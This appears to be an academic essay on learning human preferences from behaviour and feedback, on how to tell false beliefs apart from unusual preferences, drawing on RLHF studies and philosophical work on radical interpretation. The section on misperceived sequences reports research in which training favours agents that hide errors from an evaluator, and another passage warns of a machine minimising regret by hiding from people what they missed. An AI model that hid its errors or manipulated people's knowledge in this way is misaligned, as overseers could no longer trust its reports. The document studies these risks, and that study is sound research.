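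This benefit is lost when people judge the shown trajectories by cumulative advantage. A softmax demonstrator's advantage is λ log π(a | s), so their judgments reveal only what their own actions would have revealed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when a learner treats these advantages as rewards. Marklund and Van Roy show that the advantages rank policies correctly under the dynamics the person used to compute them. If those dynamics are false, the learner again infers a spurious reward.

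Whether the method works therefore depends on how people actually judge trajectories. The table shows whether a learner given unlimited data, and the real dynamics where it needs them, recovers a reward that matches the person's goals.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
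| Cumulative advantage | Only if beliefs are accurate | Only if beliefs are accurate | Only if beliefs are accurate |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the safest choice because it includes partial return as the case where v is zero. That case ignores the future, which can violate the second axiom, but Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding an imaginary state where nothing further happens. However, no choice of model protects a learner from error when people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs.

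### Which score people use

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people, who compared pairs of sequences showing a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Cumulative advantage predicted the choices better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the sequence that improved the van's prospects more.

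This is good evidence that people look beyond the steps shown, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two models. The van's moves were deterministic and the participants had learned the rules first, so for someone who judges accurately, the two models' scores differ only by the value of the starting state. An experiment that deliberately gave participants false beliefs would distinguish the models, because only cumulative advantage would favour a push against the wall after the film had shown it fail.

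People may also switch between judging decisions and judging outcomes. Someone can call buying a lottery ticket a bad decision and still prefer the film in which the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question influence which judgement people give, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to steer people towards a chosen preference model. If people may hold false beliefs, the questions should presumably be about outcomes rather than the quality of decisions.

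### Whether people imagine one steady future

The second axiom requires the person to imagine the same continuation in every comparison, but watching the trajectories may change what they imagine. A person who sees the robot push left at the edge and stay there has evidence that the grid doesn't wrap around. Their value for the edge should then fall from 9 to 4, and a learner that fits one v to all their choices will mix the two values. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling how each trajectory updates the person's beliefs, but leave this for later work.

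*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) shows that watching a single video beforehand can change which trajectory people choose. Participants chose between videos of a self-driving car driving fast and driving cautiously. Beforehand, one group of 46 saw the car drive well, a second group of 46 saw it drift and crash, and a third group of 46 saw no video. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

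They propose a version of cumulative advantage in which people imagine the policy they expect the trained agent to follow. They recommend showing people the agent's real behaviour first. In their simulated gridworld, an agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 on average when the judge knew this, and −8.45 when the judge assumed it always acted perfectly. Under the bootstrapped model, such mistaken assumptions would do no lasting harm, provided they stayed the same throughout.

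Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also use a bootstrapped score. They argue that people may not know the best policy but can extrapolate from the one they are watching. Unlike Marklund and Van Roy, they assume that people's estimate of the future is roughly right, with a bounded error. Discounting shrinks that error as segments get longer. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 61% of its original size after 50 steps and 13% after 200. But longer segments are harder to compare, and Assmus et al. find that segments can be too long as well as too short. *RLHS* (2025) extends the idea of showing more of the future by asking for feedback in hindsight, arguing that people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about predicted ones.

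The requirement that starting points don't matter in the long run fails whenever someone believes that some consequences are permanent. If they think a pit is inescapable, no finite v can represent how bad ending there is, because the loss continues forever. The two-door corridor also breaks the condition, since the person stays in whichever room they enter. Discounting would keep the values finite, and comparing trajectories of equal length that end in the same state avoids the problem.

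### People who misperceive the sequence

Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person sees every state and action. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines an agent that works in a computer terminal while the person sees only a log. Training can then favour an agent that hides errors, which makes the person overestimate the result, or one that wastes effort on detailed logs so that the person won't underestimate it. The person's false belief is then about the steps shown, so it is no longer confined to v.

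Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what the evaluator thinks they saw. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand stopped in front of a ball, and evaluators watching the video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the learner knows what they thought, it can attribute their approval to grasping.

Each sequence has a list of true feature strengths. The person perceives a possibly different list, and their rating is a weighted sum of the perceived features. The learner has to infer the weights. If the person always perceives "grasped" and "undamaged" together, the ratings determine only the sum of the two weights, so the learner can't tell how they would rate a grasped but damaged ball. One video in which they notice the damage is enough to separate the weights. Lang and Forré prove that the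 ambiguity disappears if every true list is a weighted sum of perceived lists. However, the learner has to know the perceived lists, which are again beliefs that can't be inferred from the ratings alone. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained AI models to build an approximate model of these perceptions. The learner can also introduce errors. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner estimates the hidden states itself, and the accuracy of the reward depends on those estimates.

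Limited attention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as a default tendency plus attention times the difference in reward. An even split can mean that two options are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference, and Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. The fitted ranking can be wrong even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but people often miss what is wrong with C when they compare it with A. They choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% and B over C 62%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the standard fit ranks B first. Such patterns can be detected because no single set of scores reproduces all three percentages, and Xing finds inconsistencies of this kind beyond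 sampling noise in human votes on chatbots.

Asking people which trajectory is physically plausible, instead of which they prefer, could provide evidence about their beliefs. *RENEW* (2026) asks this about pairs of imagined sequences and uses the answers to correct a program's model of the world. A person may like a sequence in which a robot passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, and still reject it as impossible. The same question would identify the person who thinks the grid wraps around, since they would accept a robot's jump from the left edge to the right as normal, whatever goal they wanted it to reach.

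## Whether to attribute puzzling behaviour to false beliefs or unusual preferences

Known goals, second environments and comparisons of outcomes can all help a learner separate beliefs from preferences. But often the learner has only the behaviour, which could come from a false belief or an unusual preference. Suppose hardly anyone comes to the two-door building for the books, and a visitor goes through the left door into the library. Either this visitor is one of the few readers, or they wanted coffee and took the wrong door. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

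### Four ways to decide

One way to explain the visitor's puzzling behaviour is to assume that they knew the layout and had unusual tastes. Economists in the revealed preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, reason this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often assume rational choice too. Armstrong and Mindermann say this assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that people who miss a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

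Another way is to assume that the visitor wants what most people want, and conclude that they made a mistake. The tennis researchers did this when they assumed that servers want to win and inferred that the servers were wrong about which serves work.

A third approach gives each explanation a probability, as Evans and colleagues do with their evenly spread prior.

Finally, a learner can refuse to choose between the explanations and act only where they agree. When several interpretations of a person are equally good but conflict, one option the philosopher David Lewis (1983) suggests in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* is to credit the person only with the beliefs and desires that all of them share. Telling the visitor what is behind each door does little harm under either explanation, but the explanations differ on where to take the visitor, so a helper who follows this rule would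 only give the information. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound limits how much such caution can help, so refusing to choose works best when some action is good under every explanation.

### What the prior does

Suppose that 5% of visitors want the library, 95% want the café, and 20% have the doors backwards whatever they want. Everyone reliably takes the door that they think leads to the room they want. Of 1,000 visitors:

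| | Know the layout | Have the doors backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Want the library | 40 go left | 10 go right |
| Want the café | 760 go right | 190 go left |

Of the 230 who go left into the library, 190 wanted coffee. The false-belief explanation therefore gets 190/230, or 83%.

Both explanations predict equally well that the visitor will go left each time, so the ratio is still 190 to 40 after a hundred visits.

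That holds only while the mistaken visitors stay mistaken. People who expect a café and walk into a library usually notice their mistake. If half of those who are still mistaken correct themselves after each visit, only about 24 of the 190 will go left on their fourth visit, as will all 40 readers who know the layout. Someone who has gone left four times then has a 37% probability of being mistaken. Persistence is therefore evidence of a real preference when the person has had chances to discover a mistake, but the driver who avoids the bridge has had no such chances.

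The table below gives the probability of a mistake after one trip through the left door, for other shares of readers and of people who are wrong about which door is which.

| Have the doors backwards | 1% want the library | 5% want the library | 30% want the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 37% |

The visitor does the same thing in all nine cases, but the inferred probability of a mistake ranges from 2% to 96%. The two explanations are equally likely when mistakes are exactly as common as the unusual preference. If 20% of people are mistaken, giving the two preferences equal weight favours the view that the visitor wanted to read, because it puts the probability of a mistake at 20%.

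### Evidence that can inform the prior

We can't infer the prior from the share of people who go left in this corridor. That share is 23%, but it would also be 23% if 23% of people wanted the library and nobody was mistaken, or if nobody wanted the library and 23% had mixed up the doors.

Choices that similar people make elsewhere can help. Suppose that in a second building with glass doors, 5% of visitors choose the library. If they are the same kind of people, 5% of the visitors to the first building want the library too. Write e for the share who have the doors backwards there. Then

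0.05 (1 − e) + 0.95 e = 0.23

and e is 20%. A learner could get both numbers in the prior this way, if it assumes that people who can see both rooms go to the one they want.

Without that assumption, the reverse explanation also fits the counts. Perhaps 95% of visitors want the library and 80% have the doors backwards. Then 19% go left because they want to read and know the layout, and 4% go left because they want coffee and are mistaken, again totalling 23%. In the glass-doored building, this explanation requires the same people to walk into a room they can see and don't want. That is implausible, but the choices alone do not rule it out.

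The learner can also use evidence about how a false belief could have arisen. Suppose an out-of-date floor plan hangs at the east entrance, which a fifth of visitors use. Of these visitors, 60% have the doors backwards, compared with 10% of those who use the west entrance, so the overall rate is still 20%. If a visitor goes left, the probability that they are mistaken rises to 97% if they came in from the east and falls to 68% if they came in from the west. Evidence about preferences works in the same way. If half of all people who carry a library card want the library, a card-holder who goes left has only a 20% chance of being mistaken, assuming that card-holders have the doors backwards as often as everyone else.

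How the visitor behaves after being corrected is even more informative. Suppose someone shows the visitor the true layout, and this changes the minds of 90% of those who had it wrong. A visitor who then switches to the right-hand door was almost certainly mistaken. If the visitor keeps going left, the probability that they were mistaken falls from 83% to 32%.

This test works only if the correction changes people's beliefs without changing their preferences. Giving people heroin, an example from the comments on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, fails this condition. People who tried the drug would be happy and behave as if they wanted it, but the drug itself may have made them want it. If so, their later behaviour is not evidence of what they wanted before. Accurately telling people what heroin does to its users would meet the condition.

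### Charity towards beliefs and desires

Philosophers studied a counterpart of this problem, called radical interpretation, long before anyone built a learner. The task is to work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of these in advance. Donald Davidson proposed the principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to see people as mostly reasonable and mostly right. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that understanding a speaker's words requires knowing their beliefs, and vice versa. Charity breaks this circle by letting the interpreter hold one fixed while working out the other.

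Davidson (1984), in *Expressing Evaluations*, extends this to desires. He imagines wanting a view into the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may not offer the view, while the other is hard to climb but certainly does. Suppose he values the hard climb exactly halfway between the best outcome, an easy climb with the view, and the worst, an easy climb without it. If he chooses the easy mountain, he must think it more likely than not to offer the view.

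An interpreter can draw this conclusion only by knowing how he values the three outcomes. If he enjoyed hard climbs for their own sake, choosing the hard mountain would be much weaker evidence of the odds he saw. Davidson concludes that interpreters must find other people's values broadly similar to their own, though only "enough to give point to our differences". He thinks they have no alternative, because a creature that we could not understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would not have thoughts at all. *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) also stresses that his theory must solve for beliefs, meanings and desires together.

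An interpreter must apply the principle of charity to both beliefs and preferences. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes only that beliefs are true, so it explains every mistake as an unusual preference. An interpreter who assumes only that preferences are ordinary makes the opposite error and treats every unusual preference as a mistake. Applying charity to both rules out the mirror-image explanation, which requires most people to be wrong about doors they can see through. But it does not settle the case of the single visitor, because one explanation needs only a false belief and the other only an unusual preference.

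Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, says more about such cases. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what Karl believes and desires. A crude kind of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers to give him those we would have had in his place, including any errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. He asks for two things in common between Karl and us:

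- a method of learning that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his
- a set of basic values that leads from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his

Lewis applies the second loosely because training can also change basic values, as when someone learns to like raw eel. On this version, a visitor who studied the outdated floor plan probably has a false belief, and one who grew up among librarians probably has the unusual preference. Lewis's principle of charity therefore relies on the same facts about a person's history that changed the probabilities above.

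One might object that what Karl ought to believe and want is only our opinion. Lewis replies by asking whether we should go by an opinion that we don't hold. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson develop the objection in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They argue that charitable interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence will arrive at different accounts of the same person, so charity cannot deliver a unique answer.

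### Whether better data could replace charity

An interpreter who knew everything Karl would do, after any evidence, would still need charity to settle what he believes and wants. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proves this in a simplified model where an interpretation assigns each possible world a probability and a value. If Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in two worlds, swapping both their probabilities and their values leaves every prediction about him unchanged. For example, suppose nothing Karl ever sees depends on whether the café's kitchen is clean. We would say he thinks it is probably clean and hopes so. An interpretation on which he thinks it is probably filthy and hopes so fits everything he would ever do just as well.

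Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition that is certainly true has a value of 0. Unless preferences have no upper limit, they determine only the product of the probability and the value a person gives each proposition. For example, someone who gives X a probability of 40% and a value of 2, and Y a probability of 50% and a value of 1, could have the same preferences as someone who gives X a probability of 80% and a value of 1, and Y a probability of 75% and a value of 0.67. The products are 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y in both cases, but the two people disagree about which is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that theories which avoid this problem either make demands that ordinary people don't meet or require information that the interpreter couldn't have.

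Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis by arguing that his theory never depended on deriving beliefs from preferences in this way. An interpretation must first fit how a person's mental states respond to evidence and cause behaviour. Limits on what it is reasonable to believe or want then mainly break ties. This seems a good answer to the technical objection, but it relies heavily on the tie-breaking principles, which Elliott acknowledges Lewis only sketched.

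### Armstrong's normative assumptions

Armstrong wants designers to state openly the principles they use to choose between explanations that fit behaviour equally well. In *Normative assumptions*, he defines a normative assumption as one that can distinguish between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, so designers cannot learn it from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human judges as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. The two researchers infer that people must already rely on normative assumptions, in the form of shared priors that go beyond simplicity and that people did not learn from observation.

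Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* considers assuming that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If the visitor walks into the library and groans, the learner then concludes that they wanted coffee. The other explanation is still possible if the visitor acts sensibly but expresses the opposite of what they feel. However, such a planner has to treat acting and speaking differently, which makes it more complicated. Armstrong suggests that a preference for simplicity can now help the learner choose between the explanations, especially after several variants of the experiment.

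The assumption needs limits. The same post warns that a machine might otherwise minimise regret, which it could do by making sure people never found out what they had missed. Armstrong proposes asking people when their regret is genuine and assuming their answers are correct. But these answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. In other research, the order of the questions changed what people reported about their own values. A designer who relies on such answers therefore has to decide whether to use those given before or after the argument.

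Armstrong and Lewis disagree about the status of these principles. Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, and he judges them by whether they give a good definition of human reward. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, he writes that someone's having certain preferences is an interpretation we choose to make, not a fact about the world. Lewis holds that the physical facts and the principles of interpretation together determine what Karl wants, as far as anything does. If two very different interpretations satisfied every known principle perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

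Lewis's view seems more natural for the visitor. The two explanations make different predictions about what the visitor will do on seeing the bookshelves, so there is something to find out. Armstrong's view is more persuasive for interpretations that make the same predictions about everything a person would ever do or say, as with the café kitchen. Both views imply that a learner needs principles that the behaviour cannot provide.

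### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Even a learner that accepts the figure of 83% still has to decide what to do. A helper can leave the visitor alone or lead them to the café. Leaving them alone serves a mistake if they wanted coffee, and leading them away overrides a real wish if they wanted to read. Let the first error cost 1 and the second cost c. The expected costs are

leave alone: 0.83 × 1 = 0.83

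lead to the café: 0.17 × c

Leading the visitor away is the better choice only if c is below 4.75, the ratio of 190 to 40.

There are two reasons to think that c is often well above 1. First, someone whom a helper wrongly overrides misses out on what they wanted and is also treated as confused when they were not. Second, the helper's error tends to be harder to detect. People who act on their own mistakes often discover them, but a helper that leads everyone to the café will never again see how people react to the library, so it loses the evidence that could have corrected it.

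In other cases, going along with a mistake is far worse than interrupting a deliberate choice. If someone is about to drive onto a collapsed bridge, the mistake could kill them, while stopping them for a minute does very little harm. A driver who knew about the collapse and had a reason to go on could still explain. Stopping the driver is then right even if a mistake is quite unlikely. If going along with a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, a 0.1% probability of a mistake is enough. This interference is acceptable because it is brief and reversible, and a permanent barrier would need a separate justification.

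The helper can also tell the visitor what is behind the doors. Suppose this causes a loss of 0.1 in time and annoyance, whatever the visitor wants. If it always works, it is better than leaving them alone, and better than leading them to the café if c is above 0.58. If one in ten mistaken visitors ignores the information, the expected loss rises to 0.18, about the same as for leading them away when c is 1. If c is higher, telling them is still the best of the three options. This option isn't available to a learner that has only old records, or one that studies animals.

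### The objection from minorities

A prior in favour of ordinary preferences puts people with unusual ones at a disadvantage. Among the 1,000 visitors, a learner that always assumes people want coffee is right about 950 and wrong about all 50 who want the library. A learner that always assumes accurate beliefs is right about only 800, but it misreads 20% of each group.

Calculating a probability does not remove the problem if the learner then acts on whichever explanation is more likely. With the numbers above, it would treat all 230 people who go left as mistaken coffee drinkers, including those who go left to read. Seeing the readers go left every day would not correct the error, because the probability stays at 83% however often they repeat the choice.

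Lewis would reply that the presumption can be overridden. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* compares two interpretations of a person's intentions: that they intend to add, or that they intend to "quadd", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large ones. Addition is the default interpretation when no evidence favours either. A person could still intend to quadd, for instance by deciding to tease philosophers and saying so, but they would have to go out of their way. Similarly, a visitor can say that they came for the books. This answers the objection that the learner can never recognise an unusual preference. The burden is still unequal, since coffee drinkers never have to explain themselves, but a learner can reduce it by asking once, believing the answer and remembering it.

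Another reply is that an unusual desire can still be intelligible. Lewis's example of a desire we should hesitate to attribute to anyone, which Elliott quotes, is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Wanting to read is intelligible, however few people in the building want to. Charity of this kind keeps most minorities' wishes from being ruled out, because it considers only whether a wish makes sense for someone with that history. But once the learner estimates how likely each explanation is, the 5% figure affects the result again.

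In his *Postscripts*, Lewis argues that the right interpretation of Karl is the one assigned by the scheme that works best for Karl's kind, even if it works less well for Karl himself. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If a certain hardware state means that a number is stored in most calculators of that model, it means the same in the faulty one. Karl can still have unusual desires under this scheme, because it interprets inner states and doesn't give everyone the same desires. If Karl is in the state that in most people amounts to wanting to read, then he wants to read, even if hardly anyone else in the building is in that state. A learner that sees only behaviour can't apply the scheme this way because it doesn't observe inner states.

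Lewis also admits that it can be unclear which kind a person belongs to. This matters a great deal for a prior, since the probability that a visitor who goes left is mistaken was 83% for visitors in general but 20% for those with a library card. A group that is a minority in one population can be the majority in a better-chosen one, so a learner should use what it knows about the individual before relying on the average.

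Presuming that people's beliefs are accurate also harms those with bad information. Of the 200 visitors who come in past the outdated floor plan, 120 mix up the doors, and a learner that assumes everyone's beliefs are correct infers the wrong preferences for all 120. In practice, newcomers and people who have been deceived would suffer most.

Assuming that half of all visitors want the library might seem fairer, but it would make the learner underestimate how many of them are mistaken. The learner would put the probability of a mistake at 20% and usually leave people alone. Suppose that telling a visitor about the doors carries a loss of 0.3 and always works. With the invented prior, the expected loss from doing nothing is only 0.2, so the learner stays silent while 190 people in every 1,000 walk into the wrong room. If the learner instead keeps the true 5% and sets the loss from overriding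 a real wish at 5, the expected loss is 0.83 for doing nothing, 0.87 for leading the visitor away and 0.3 for speaking up. It therefore tells everyone who goes left what is behind the door, and those who want the library still go in.
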